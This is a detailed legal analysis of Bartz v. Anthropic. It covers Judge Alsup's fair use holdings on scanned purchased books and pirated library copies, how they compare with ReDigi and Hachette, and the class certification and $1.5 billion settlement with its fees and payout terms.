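*Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) names two of Anthropic's suppliers, Better World Books and the British firm World of Books. Anthropic bought tens of thousands of books at a time. Its scanning contractor said the company wanted to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. The contractor cut off the spines with a hydraulic machine and scanned the pages with industrial imaging equipment, and the paper went for recycling. The PDFs Anthropic got back included paperback covers, and the company built its own catalogue of the collection.

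Other companies now do the same. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* used a tracking device to follow a rare book to a site in Las Vegas where Amazon scans and destroys books for AI training. Anthropic says it buys through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the public anger has been about the destruction, but in Alsup's reasoning it helped Anthropic.

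### A narrower reason than Anthropic's

The two sides agreed on what Anthropic had done to the books but disagreed about the legal consequences. Anthropic argued that training justified the scanning. Alsup had already decided that the central library was a separate use that needed its own justification, and he found one unrelated to training.

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that converting a print book into a file "to save space and enable searchability was transformative for that reason alone". Each file replaced a book Anthropic had bought, and the authors had no evidence that anyone outside the company had received one. He therefore treated the file as if it were the paper book in the library.

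The judge's reasoning was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own argument in one respect. Saving shelf space can't excuse the pirated downloads, because those files didn't replace paper copies that Anthropic lawfully owned.

Alsup's reason covers even scanned books that no model ever trained on, which would have been hard to protect with an argument based on training. It would also still hold if a higher court decided that training was not fair use. Anthropic could then keep and search its scans, but it could not train on them without permission.

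### What owning a book allows

Alsup started from section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, which entitles the owner of a lawfully made copy "to sell or otherwise dispose of the possession of that copy". This rule, called the first sale doctrine, is why second-hand bookshops don't need a publisher's permission. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had bought its books "fair and square" and could keep them in its library for all ordinary uses.

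Section 109 does not allow anyone to copy a book, though. It limits the copyright owner's right to control distribution. As Leval (2018) pointed out in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Redigi Inc*, it does not limit the separate right to control reproduction. Alsup accepted that the scanning raised a further issue and turned to fair use to resolve it.

Alsup reasoned mainly that storage and searchability are not part of what an author creates, since a novel's bulk comes from the paper and a searchable index is information about the text. A company that changes only those things has not taken any of the author's expression for a new audience. He drew on several earlier cases to support this.

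In *Texaco*, the case about photocopied journal articles, the trial judge, Leval, wrote that if Texaco had copied the articles onto microfilm to save space, this might have been a persuasive transformative use. The appeals court agreed that reducing bulk might have tilted the first fair use factor towards Texaco "if these purposes were dominant". Both comments are dicta, remarks that the judges did not need in order to decide the case and that do not bind later courts.

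Anthropic does not easily meet the appeals court's condition, because saving space was hardly the dominant purpose of its project. It bought the books to scan them, rather than scanning a library it already owned that had run out of shelf space, and Saueurs reported that its executives wanted to teach Claude "how to write well" instead of "low quality internet speak". Alsup's answer has to be that the test is objective. He looked at what Anthropic did with the copies, which was to keep them in a searchable library. That is consistent with his refusal to let Anthropic's plans for training excuse its downloads, but it makes the comparison with microfilm less natural than he suggested.

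*Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), often called *Sony Betamax*, is a stronger precedent because it comes from the Supreme Court and the point decided the case. Film studios had sued the maker of a home video recorder. The Court held that people who recorded a television programme to watch later had copied it but not taken anything the copyright owner was entitled to keep. Alsup thought it important that the Court expected most viewers not to pass their recordings on.

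Alsup used *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) to mark the limit of the format-change argument. Napster's users exchanged music files over the internet, and the company defended some of this as space-shifting, or moving music one already owns to a more convenient place. The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence because the system also made the files available to other people, which multiplied the copies.

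Alsup then compared the number of copies in each case. Google's scanning, home recording and the imagined microfilm each added at least one copy, and Napster's users had added millions. Anthropic ended with the same number it had bought, so he concluded that its use was "even more clearly transformative" than the three that courts had approved of. The comparison shows that Anthropic did little harm, but counting copies is an odd way to measure transformation. Google's scans did something new by letting the public search millions of books, and Anthropic's library did the same for its own engineers.

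### The price of a digital copy

Publishers sell print and digital editions separately, and the authors also argued that they might have charged Anthropic more for a digital copy. Alsup assumed that they could have done so if the law had barred the format change, but he held that they had no right to the difference in price.

Alsup relied on *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), in which a student imported textbooks that the publisher sold cheaply in Thailand, then resold them in the United States. The Supreme Court allowed this and wrote that copyright does not include "a right to divide markets" or to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

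Kirtsaeng resold the books he had imported without copying them. The case therefore shows that a publisher can't use copyright to stop a cheap lawful copy from competing with an expensive one, but not that the owner of the cheap copy may reproduce it to avoid buying the expensive one. Alsup dealt with this by asking whether Anthropic had taken the substance of any of the exclusive rights in section 106. He saw no real gain in copies, because each scan had replaced a printed book. Anthropic had distributed nothing. In his view, it also hadn't made a derivative work, because scanning added nothing to the text and removed nothing from it.

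This reasoning produced the following result on the four factors:

| Factor | Alsup's finding on the scanned books | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the use | Strongly for fair use | Anthropic changed only how it stored and searched books it owned |
| Nature of the work | Slightly against | The books were expressive |
| Amount taken | For fair use | Replacing a whole book requires copying all of it, and no surplus copy remained |
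| Effect on the market | Neutral | Any lost digital sales were not sales the Act reserves to authors |

Anthropic's commercial motive did not change the first finding. Alsup accepted that the company had benefited, since it would not otherwise have gone to the trouble. He thought the question was whether Anthropic had exploited something that belonged to the authors.

On the fourth factor, Alsup assumed that Anthropic would have bought new digital copies from the authors if it had not found used print ones. This is a loss to the authors, because they receive nothing from second-hand sales. They also argued that digital files leak more easily than paper books, so the format change itself put their sales at risk. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic intended to share the files or could not protect them from outsiders. If copies did leak, the authors could sue over those.

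### ReDigi and the Internet Archive

Two Second Circuit decisions support the opposite conclusion, and Alsup cited neither. They do not bind a judge in California, but Alsup used the same court's opinions in *Texaco* and the Google Books cases throughout his ruling.

ReDigi let people resell songs they had bought from Apple's iTunes store, and its engineers tried to avoid making a second copy. The software broke a song into blocks of about four thousand bytes, copied each block into temporary memory, deleted the original block from the seller's computer and sent the copy to ReDigi's server. The seller's file shrank as the server's grew, so the complete song was never in both places. Leval, writing for the court, held that storing the song on the server still created a new copy. He wrote that "the counterbalancing destruction" of the old copy did not allow judges to ignore the words of the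 statute.

Leval reached that conclusion when deciding whether ReDigi had reproduced the songs at all, and he considered fair use separately. It therefore need not contradict Alsup's fair use reasoning, which depends on one copy replacing another. ReDigi lost on fair use mainly because it ran a marketplace. A used music file is as good as a new one, and ReDigi's customers would otherwise have bought the songs from the record companies. Anthropic, by contrast, did not sell its scans to anyone.

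In a footnote, Leval wrote that copying songs solely to store a user's own music on ReDigi's server, a use close to Anthropic's library, would likely be fair use, as home recording was in *Sony*. He also excluded from his ruling the harmless copies that computers make in ordinary operation, if they do not compete with the copyright owner. Alsup could have quoted both passages to support his holding.

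*Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2024, is harder to reconcile with Alsup's ruling. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, scanned print books and lent the scans for free on its website. Many of the books came from Better World Books, which later supplied Anthropic. After scanning, a partner organisation stored the paper books in shipping containers and kept them out of circulation. Except for a few months in 2020, the Archive never lent more digital copies of a title at once than it and its partner libraries held in print. Four publishers sued over 127 books and won on every fair use factor, even though the judges accepted that the Archive's use was not commercial.

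Unlike Anthropic, the Archive gave whole books to the public. It had 5.9 million users, who borrowed about 70,000 books a day. The judges stressed this when they distinguished the Google Books cases, where Google had also scanned entire books but had not shown readers the full copies. In this respect Anthropic is much closer to Google than to the Archive, so a court could follow *Hachette* and still let Anthropic keep its scans.

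Destroying the paper copies is a less convincing difference. Readers can't use a book in a sealed shipping container any more than they can use one that has been destroyed. The Archive's one-for-one lending did not help it because other people were reading the scans, not because it had kept the originals.

Some of the Second Circuit's reasoning conflicts with Alsup's even if nobody shares the files. The court wrote that digitising a printed work "is not transformative" because it changes only the material object that carries the work. It took that description from its earlier opinion in *Texaco*, which Alsup also cited for the remark about bulk. Alsup had treated the fact that only the physical form changed as the reason the use was transformative.

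The courts also read the definition of a derivative work differently. The Copyright Act lists examples such as translations and abridgments, and then "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit quoted those words and called the recasting of a novel as an e-book a "paradigmatic" derivative work. Alsup quoted the list but stopped just before those words. He relied on a later part of the definition, under which some modifications count only if they amount to an original work of authorship, and a plain scan does not. The authors had made no claim about derivative works, so Anthropic could not be liable for making one. But the Second Circuit discussed derivative works to explain why a change of format is too slight to be transformative, and the lack of a claim does not fully answer that point.

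Alsup and the *Hachette* judges also disagree about market harm. The *Hachette* judges counted harm to the market for a work "without regard to format", so a lost e-book sale was a loss like any other. They also held it against the Archive that it had advertised its service to libraries with the words "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" Alsup's holding allows a company to avoid buying a book again for its own use. The Archive's service was far more harmful because it offered that saving to everyone, but a court that followed the Second Circuit would probably count the authors' lost digital sales against Anthropic instead of calling the factor neutral, as Alsup did.

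Alsup's finding of fair use therefore looks safer than his description of the scanning as transformative. *Sony* allowed home recording before courts used the word "transformative", and a judge could approve Anthropic's scanning in the same way, as a more convenient form of access for someone who had already paid. But a company's commercial motive counts for more when its use is less transformative, and Anthropic, unlike the home viewers in *Sony*, was building a commercial product.

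### One novel, three outcomes

Suppose a company buys a used paperback of Bartz's *The Lost Night*, scans it, pulps the paper and keeps the file on its own servers. Alsup's holding fully covers this, because the company still has only one copy, which it can now search.

If the company scans the paperback and puts it back on the shelf, the holding no longer covers the scan. The company has two copies after paying for one and has saved no space, so Alsup's finding that there was "no surplus copying" would not apply. The company could still argue that making the book searchable is enough to justify the scan, because courts allowed Google's scans and home recordings, which also added a copy. This argument is reasonable, but Alsup's ruling did not test it. It becomes much weaker if the company then sells the paperback. Section 109 permits the sale, but the company would keep the novel after giving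 up the copy that entitled it to have one, and the buyer might otherwise have bought a new copy from Bartz's publisher.

Alsup's holding depended on the company not sharing the scanned files. If the company sends a file to a business partner or posts it online, the holding no longer protects it, even if it has destroyed the paper copy. The *ReDigi* decision suggests that deleting the company's own file after sending it would not help, because the recipient's copy is new. Lending the file to one reader at a time would not help either if a court followed *Hachette*.

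Alsup's holding on scanning covers only storing and searching the digital file, even for a company that destroys the paper copy and shares nothing. Training on the file depends on his separate holding about training copies. He did not rule on extra copies that the scanning contractors may have made, because neither side had raised them. A company that borrows a book from a library or licenses an e-book would need a different argument, because it has no paper copy of its own to replace.

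## Pirated books kept in a library: why the judge refused fair use

Alsup's reasoning about the scans did not apply to the pirated files, because those files did not replace paper books Anthropic owned. The company had to argue that training justified the downloads. Alsup agreed that training was fair use but rejected the argument, because he thought Anthropic had acquired the files for a different use.

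### A library as its own use

Alsup held that pirating books to build a research library, and keeping them in case they were needed, was "its own use", which he did not consider transformative. A university or company library stores books so that people can draw on their facts, analysis and writing when needed. Alsup thought Anthropic's library served the same purpose and replaced one the company could have paid for. Training was only one possible use of the books.

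Alsup relied mainly on Anthropic's plan to keep the files "forever", even those it would never train on again, and on the fact that hundreds of engineers had access to them. Some engineers had made copies for purposes other than training, and Alsup found no internal controls on access or use. Google and the university libraries, by contrast, had protected their scans with technical safeguards and legal agreements.

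On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic's pirated copies infringed from the moment of download. Section 106 lets copyright owners stop someone from making a copy, but not from keeping one, and Alsup treated the retention mainly as evidence of why Anthropic had made the copies. The law firm Baker Botts attributes Anthropic's liability to its "continued retention" of pirated works, which could wrongly suggest that deleting the files in time would have solved the problem.

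Three weeks after the ruling, Anthropic's lawyers challenged Alsup's evidence in the company's *Motion for an Order Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), a request for an appeals court to review the ruling before trial. They said "forever" came from a 2024 document about buying and scanning print books, written two or three years after the downloads. The same document used "general purpose" to describe a model, not a library. Turvey, whose testimony Alsup had quoted, joined the company only in 2024 and had no first-hand knowledge of the earlier downloads. When the authors' lawyers asked him whether building a research library was "one and the same" as training language models, he said yes.

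These points weaken the part of the finding that relies on employees' words, but they do less to explain why Anthropic kept the files. The company said it trains one model after another, so if it deleted its data it would have to download and process everything again. It added that a developer that deleted its data could be accused of destroying evidence. Future training explains why Anthropic kept books it might use again, but not why it kept books it had ruled out using.

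Anthropic complained that nobody had argued for a separate library use before Alsup found one. He answered in August, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), which refused to pause the case. He pointed out that both sides had cited cases about "library-building", and that Anthropic's own brief had described collecting books as a step that came before training. Anthropic had still not said which pirated books it had trained on, and Alsup wrote that "for all we know, most were never used". This point was hard to answer because Anthropic had to prove its defence and held the records.

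### Bad faith and good intentions

For the purposes of its motion, Anthropic accepted that it had downloaded the books in bad faith, but argued that this could not "short-circuit" the fair use analysis. Alsup agreed that he was not basing his decision on bad faith.

The Supreme Court has not been consistent on whether a copier's bad faith matters to fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a case about a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs, it wrote that fair use "presupposes good faith and fair dealing". In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it doubted that bad faith matters at all. Alsup followed *Warhol*, the most recent decision, under which a judge looks at what the copier did with the work. Anthropic's knowledge that the files were pirated would matter only if a court found infringement, because willful infringement can lead to higher damages.

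Alsup's finding about the library doesn't depend on his references to piracy and stealing, but they may lead some readers to doubt that he put bad faith aside. *Judge Alsup's Solomonic judgment on fair use in AI training* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) cites a count of 58 references to pirates or piracy and at least seven to stealing. The post notes that the Supreme Court warned against equating infringement with theft in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), since an infringer does not wholly deprive the owner of the work's use.

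Anthropic also argued that its goal was highly transformative, so every copy made in pursuit of that goal shared its purpose. Alsup replied that Anthropic could not rely on good intentions to establish fair use after arguing that bad intentions could not defeat it. He considered Anthropic's statements about building a "research library" relevant only because they helped to show what the company did.

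Alsup accepted that a copier may sometimes use an unauthorised source. In one earlier case, critics of a group he called a cult had quoted from its training manual, which the group gave only to trainees who signed confidentiality agreements. In another, a history book included drawings of photographs that nobody could buy or borrow. Google's image search had copied some pirated pictures, but only because they were on the web pages it was indexing. In Anthropic's case, Alsup wrote, "piracy was the point", and the company could have bought the authors' books, as it later did.

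Alsup also contrasted Anthropic with the search engine in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), which deleted its full-sized images as soon as it had made thumbnails. Anthropic objected that the judges in that case had never asked how quickly the copies were used or deleted, and that a developer needs time to collect, assess and clean a training set. The objection seems right, because the earlier cases do not make prompt deletion a condition of fair use, though it is useful evidence that a copy had only one purpose.

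The company's lawyers reminded Alsup that at the May hearing he had said he was "not sure Texaco is on point", because Anthropic had used the books directly for training. They also relied on *Google v. Oracle*. Google had copied parts of Oracle's code for the same reason Oracle's predecessor had written it, to let programmers carry out particular tasks. The Supreme Court looked beyond that to Google's aim of creating new products for smartphones. In its *Reply in Support of Motion for an Order Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), Anthropic said Alsup had stopped his analysis too early when he described its purpose as making books available for further uses. It argued that, as an AI company, it could use any library only to develop models.

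The problem with this argument is that nearly everything an AI company does helps to develop its models. Texaco could have said that all its scientists' photocopies served its ultimate purpose of developing better products, and it still lost. If a judge defines the purpose so broadly, a company can justify its copying largely by pointing to its line of business.

### Sega and Connectix

Anthropic's best Ninth Circuit precedents were about reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works. One was *Sega*, the case about game cartridges. In the other, *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's software to make a program that ran PlayStation games on a computer. The court excused these intermediate copies, which were made while developing a new product. Anthropic argued that its downloads were intermediate copies too, and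 that the Ninth Circuit had looked only at the "ultimate use".

Alsup disagreed with this account. He wrote that the judges in *Sega* had considered the initial, intermediate and final copies and reached a single result because all of them served one purpose. The defendant in that case had also started from cartridges it had bought, and Connectix had allegedly bought an authorised copy first.

The Ninth Circuit had interpreted necessary copying broadly to avoid creating an "artificial hurdle" for engineers. For example, an engineer who restarts a computer while studying a program makes another copy of it, and should not lose the defence for doing so. Alsup thought this reasoning did not justify giving the copier an "artificial head start" by treating even the first copy as an intermediate one.

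*Connectix* helps Anthropic on one point. Alsup counted it against Anthropic that some of its copies were neither necessary for training nor used for it, but the Ninth Circuit had not denied Connectix the fair use defence for making more copies than it needed. Anthropic also argued that it could not know which books made good training data until it had examined them, and Judge Chhabria accepted a similar argument about Meta's downloads two days after Alsup's ruling. A firmer distinction is that both reverse-engineering cases, as Alsup described them, began with a purchase, so neither shows that a company may pirate what it wants to study.

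Anthropic also cited cases in which judges had not looked into earlier copies. In *Campbell*, nobody asked how many surplus copies of "Oh, Pretty Woman" 2 Live Crew had made in the studio. Alsup replied that a court does not decide a question nobody has raised.

### Books it could have borrowed

Finally, Anthropic argued that it could have obtained the books lawfully without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library, as Google had, or buying them second-hand, as it later did. Alsup answered that Anthropic "did not do those things".

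This reply is correct but brief, and the argument poses some difficulty for Alsup's finding under the fourth factor. He wrote that the pirated copies "plainly displaced demand for Authors' books", one for one. If Anthropic would otherwise have bought used books, the authors lost no direct payment. But someone once bought each used book new, and a company that buys one leaves fewer for other readers, while the number of downloads is unlimited.

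Alsup's better reason, which does not depend on what Anthropic would have bought, is that the fourth factor requires a judge to consider what would happen if the law generally permitted this kind of conduct. People could then take any book they might otherwise buy if they loosely intended a transformative use. Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that letting people take any textbook for research "would destroy the academic publishing market". So it did not help Anthropic to argue that one lost sale was too small to matter, or that Claude did not replace the authors' books.

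Alsup found that the other two factors also weighed against fair use for the pirated library, so Anthropic lost on all four. The nature of the books counted against fair use for all the copies. As for the amount taken, Anthropic had tried to acquire every book it could in case some proved useful, and for that purpose "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much". In August he added that Anthropic had downloaded many books without using any of their content to train a model.

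### A remark that did not decide the case

Alsup doubted that a company could ever show that it needed to take a book from a pirate site if it could have bought or borrowed it. He called this kind of piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used the copy for a transformative purpose such as training and then discarded it.

In the next paragraph he said he "need not decide this case on that rule", because Anthropic had not used its copies only for training. His remark about the rule is therefore dictum. The holding covers pirated copies that a company acquires and keeps as a general-purpose library.

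Anthropic still took the dictum seriously, because Alsup could adopt it as a rule and reject the company's defence even if Anthropic proved at trial that it had no general-purpose library. Its lawyers argued that section 107 does not mention where a copy came from, and that fair use always involves copying without permission. They also said that no market could have supplied digital books in the quantity the company needed, and that a third party's infringement should not count against a later transformative use.

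*ChatGPT Is Eating the World* also disagreed with such a broad rule, and asked how a "pirated" copy differs from one that is merely unauthorised. Search engines copy web pages without permission, and few people call that piracy. The blog suggested that the term might apply when someone takes a work for free that is available only for payment. If courts used the term more broadly, a rule against piracy could become a requirement to get a licence, which would leave little of the fair use defence. Alsup limited his remark to "otherwise available copies", so it may not apply to a book that nobody can buy or borrow.

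In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Authors Alliance says that developers should use authorised copies where they can, but that buying, cutting up and scanning millions of dollars' worth of books is not realistic for a small team of academic researchers. A rule requiring lawful copies would cost Anthropic money but might prevent those researchers from doing the work at all.

In August, Alsup himself seemed to leave more room for the defence. He objected to a rule that would let AI companies pirate books without showing how far the books were "actually and solely used for a fair use". He also said that Anthropic could still try to prove at trial that it had used the books only to train its models, and that he would decide fair use after a jury had found the facts. Such proof would have been pointless if he had already held that downloading an available book from a pirate site always infringes.

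### Whether training on pirated files was fair use

Alsup granted summary judgment "that the training use was a fair use", without excluding books that came from the pirate sites. But he refused to rule that the pirated library copies "must be treated as training copies", and he didn't directly say in the order whether Anthropic could train on copies made from pirated files.

Many lawyers and scholars read the decision narrowly. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) says Alsup found fair use in training models on purchased books. Bruni's *Training on Trial* (2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both describe the holding as one about lawfully acquired works. IP Update, a legal news site, goes further and says Alsup explicitly rejected fair use as a defence for using pirated copies as training data. *In Copyright Wins for Anthropic and Meta, Judges Leave Ample Room*,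 from Tech Policy Press, says the ruling applies only to books that Anthropic bought and digitised.

The Authors Guild read the ruling more broadly, although it disliked the result. It said Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use "however obtained", even though the downloads were not.

The Guild's reading fits the order better. Alsup described how Anthropic had trained different models on parts of Books3, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and he found that at least one work by each author had gone through every stage from the library to a trained model. He then analysed the training copies without separating them by source. A month before the ruling, he told the parties he was inclined to say that Anthropic "did violate the Copyright Act but the subsequent uses were fair use", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic’s AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025).

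The copyright owners' lawyers later seemed to accept this. Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025) reports that in August they told the Ninth Circuit that summary judgment had left only allegations that Anthropic pirated and kept books en masse. They were opposing an early appeal, so they had a reason to make the remaining case look small, though they also had a reason to preserve a claim about training on pirated books if they thought they still had one.

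The narrow reading reflects a tension in the order. A company may infringe copyright by downloading a book and then lawfully copy the same file to train a model, because Alsup judged each use separately. If an engineer copied the library's pirated file of *The Herd* into a training set, the training copy would be fair use, but the library copy would not, and making the training copy would not excuse keeping the pirated one.

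His later order on class certification supports this interpretation, since he wrote that Anthropic was "liable for all pirated copies regardless of whether they were used for training". The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarises the ruling as finding that the pirated library was not transformative, even where Anthropic later trained on the books. Authors Alliance worried that companies could get around the distinction by always training one model on everything. Under Alsup's approach, this would not protect a company that also kept the files for other uses, because the library copies would still infringe.

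Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, makes the narrower point that Alsup did not rule on whether downloading a book from a pirate site for training could itself be fair use. This is compatible with the broad reading, which concerns the copies made after the download.

The disagreement had little effect on how much Anthropic might owe, because copyright owners receive statutory damages per work, not per copy. It would matter more to an author challenging a trained model rather than the library.

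### What Alsup sent to trial

The authors had not moved for summary judgment, so Alsup could not give them a judgment that Anthropic had infringed. He denied Anthropic's motion on the pirated copies and ordered a trial about those copies and the resulting damages. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) describes him as ruling that the copying was not fair use while allowing that question to go to trial. Both parts of that description reflect what he wrote. He said fair use did not justify the pirated library, but he reached that conclusion by accepting the authors' version of the facts. A jury could still have found different facts, which might have led to a different answer.

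Alsup added to the confusion when he wrote in the class certification order that Anthropic "is liable". After Anthropic objected, he said in August that the company would have "every opportunity" to prove its defence at trial. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided what the library was for.

Alsup also did not decide whether engineers could make copies from the library for purposes other than training, writing that "nothing is foreclosed" about those copies. He did not address whether Anthropic had also copied parts of the authors' books when it collected reviews, academic papers and blog posts, because neither side had raised this.

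Alsup also did not rule on any copies used in the software that filters Claude's output. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it used the LibGen books to run a filter that helps prevent Claude from reproducing copyrighted text. It offered this as evidence that its library existed only to support its models. But checking output is a different use from training, and Alsup had relied on Anthropic's filtering when he found the training fair. A court might well approve of copies that help protect authors, but under Alsup's approach Anthropic would have to justify them separately.

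## From the ruling to the $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic had won on training and scanning, but it still faced a trial on 1 December 2025 over the pirated library. A party in a US federal court usually has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal, but under Section 1292(b) of the Judicial Code, a trial judge may send a legal question to the appeals court early if the question controls the case, there is real room for disagreement about it, and a quick answer could shorten the lawsuit.

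On 14 July 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to send the Ninth Circuit two questions about the part of the ruling it had lost. It had already argued both before him. They were whether to judge each step of the copying separately, and how much an unauthorised source should count against the copier. Judge Chhabria had taken a different view of both in the Meta case, and Anthropic pointed out that most of the leading AI companies were accused of similar downloads. It warned that a trial might prove unnecessary or have to be repeated under a different legal test.

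### A class limited to pirated books

Three days later, Alsup greatly enlarged the case by certifying a class. Certification lets a few plaintiffs sue for everyone with the same claim, and the result binds every member who does not opt out. Anthropic had objected that identifying the books and their owners would be a nightmare. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup answered that Anthropic's own records solved most of the problem. While downloading the LibGen files, an Anthropic co-founder had also downloaded the site's catalogue. It listed titles, authors, ISBNs (the standard numbers for published books) and each file's hash value, a short code computed from the file's contents. Computing the hash of one of Anthropic's files and matching it to the catalogue would show which book the file was meant to be. Anthropic's expert had found only ten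 files out of five million with no book in them.

The authors had also proposed classes for Books3 and for the scanned books, but Alsup refused both. The Books3 files came with too little information about titles and authors, and were less often complete.

The class that remained covered LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, but far fewer works than the seven million files Anthropic had downloaded. Alsup counted each work once, however many copies Anthropic had, because damages are per work. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. The five-year limit let the court presume that the registration certificates were accurate, and the second requirement made owners eligible for statutory damages.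 Copyright exists without registration, so someone could own the copyright to a pirated book and still fall outside the class.

Alsup told the authors' lawyers to draw up a list of qualifying books by 1 September. The final list has 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the number of files. The class includes legal owners, often publishers, and beneficial owners, such as authors who have signed over their rights in return for royalties. Bartz and Johnson had transferred their copyrights to their own companies, so those companies represented the class alongside Graeber.

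### Trying to stop the trial

Anthropic asked Alsup to pause the case, and on 31 July it petitioned the Ninth Circuit under Rule 23(f), which lets an appeals court review class certification immediately. According to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025), the company said Alsup had rushed to approve a class of nearly seven million potential claimants.

Alsup refused the pause on 11 August. In his order, he confirmed that he hoped to take inactive status around the end of the year, but said he had set the trial date at the start of the case and never moved it. He wanted the appeals court to have a full trial record instead of Anthropic's "self-serving and sanitized declarations".

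Anthropic had argued that it might lose so heavily that it could not survive long enough to appeal. A losing defendant usually has to post a bond to stop the winner from collecting while an appeal is pending, and a bond on a huge award could destroy the company. Alsup wrote that if Anthropic lost big, "it will be because what it did wrong was also big," and he called the argument a "doomsday calculation" that assumed defeat on every point.

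Two days later the company asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency pause. It argued that sending notices to as many as seven million people would irreparably harm its reputation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025).

Before the end of August, the two sides told Alsup they had agreed on terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Settlement in Principle* (2025) cancelled the 28 August hearing on Anthropic's section 1292(b) request. Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review* says that Alsup had already denied that request on 12 August. This seems to be a misreading, since his 11 August order refused only the pause and the hearing stayed on his calendar. The Ninth Circuit had received full briefing on the class petition but had not decided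 it when the parties settled.

### What a trial could have cost

Statutory damages are sums that the Copyright Act fixes within limits for each infringed work, and an owner can claim them without proving any loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. For willful infringement the maximum rises to $150,000. Across the 482,460 works on the list, the possible totals were as follows:

| Amount per work | Basis | Total |
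| --- | --- | --- |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without willfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle and spoke of damages upwards of $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). That is roughly $150,000 for each of seven million files, a total that the limits on the class had already made unrealistic. Even with those limits, damages could reach $72 billion, many times what Anthropic earned in a year.

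A jury would probably not have awarded the maximum for every book, since the most common award in copyright cases is $750. But an average of $7,500 per work, a twentieth of the maximum, would have cost Anthropic $3.6 billion, more than twice the settlement. The evidence on willfulness was also bad for Anthropic, because a co-founder knew that the copies were unauthorised.

Winning on training did little to reduce this risk, because one infringing library copy of a book would make Anthropic liable for that book even if every training copy was fair use. Anthropic could have avoided liability by persuading a jury that it had kept the files only for training. If the jury had disagreed, Anthropic would have owed at least $362 million.

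The class had reasons to settle too. Members would have received nothing if Anthropic had proved fair use at trial, and Alsup could still have decertified the class. A large verdict might have led to years of appeals, including over whether an enormous statutory award to a large class violates due process. The settlement gave members about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 per cent of the maximum. That seems reasonable, given that the evidence of copying was strong but the fair use defence was unsettled.

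### Approval by two judges

Alsup was at first unwilling to approve the deal. On 8 September he said he planned to reject it for now, then postponed his decision. He worried that the lawyers were making an agreement behind the scenes that they would force "down the throat of authors". He wanted to know how so many owners would share the money and who would resolve their disputes.

On 22 September the parties returned with a plan for an optional equal split between author and publisher for most books, and a different method for educational works. Alsup had doubts about leaving ownership disputes to an administrator and a special master (a neutral court appointee), but accepted the arrangement provided class members were clearly told about it. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Bloomberg Law reports that he said Anthropic could have bought paper copies for as little as $1 each. Even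 at $30 a book for purchase and scanning, the whole list would have cost about $14.5 million, or about 1% of the settlement.

Alsup wrote that he was about to take inactive status and would leave the decision on the lawyers' fees to his successor (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order*, 2025). The case passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín. She held a hearing on 14 May 2026 but delayed her decision to look into the objections, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by Currier (2026). She gave the settlement final approval on 20 July (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

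Martínez-Olguín awarded the lawyers $101.6 million in fees. They had first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million, nearly seven times the value of their time at their hourly rates. She also awarded the three class representatives $15,000 each, instead of the $50,000 each had requested.

Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) puts the final number of claimed works at 449,731, or 93 per cent of the list. None of the fund goes back to Anthropic, so the money for unclaimed works goes to the claimants. This nearly offsets the fees and expenses, leaving about $3,060 per claimed work before interest. An author who splits the award equally with a publisher gets about $1,530.

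Claimants will receive their money in stages because Anthropic is paying the settlement in stages. It had paid $1.05 billion plus interest by August 2026 and owes another $450 million plus interest by 25 September 2027. In September, class counsel estimated the first instalment at $2,203.56 per work. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, later listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected start of payments.

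### What the settlement releases

Class members gave up their claims about "past AI inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of the listed works before 25 August 2025, up to the point where a model produces output. They kept every claim about outputs, including past outputs, and every claim about what Anthropic does from that date on. Owners of books not on the list gave up no claims.

For example, a novelist whose book is listed can no longer sue over the LibGen download, or over a model that Anthropic trained on the book in 2024. She could still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter, or if Anthropic copied the book again in 2026 to train a new model. In the second case, Anthropic would have to defend the new training as fair use, because the settlement gives it no licence.

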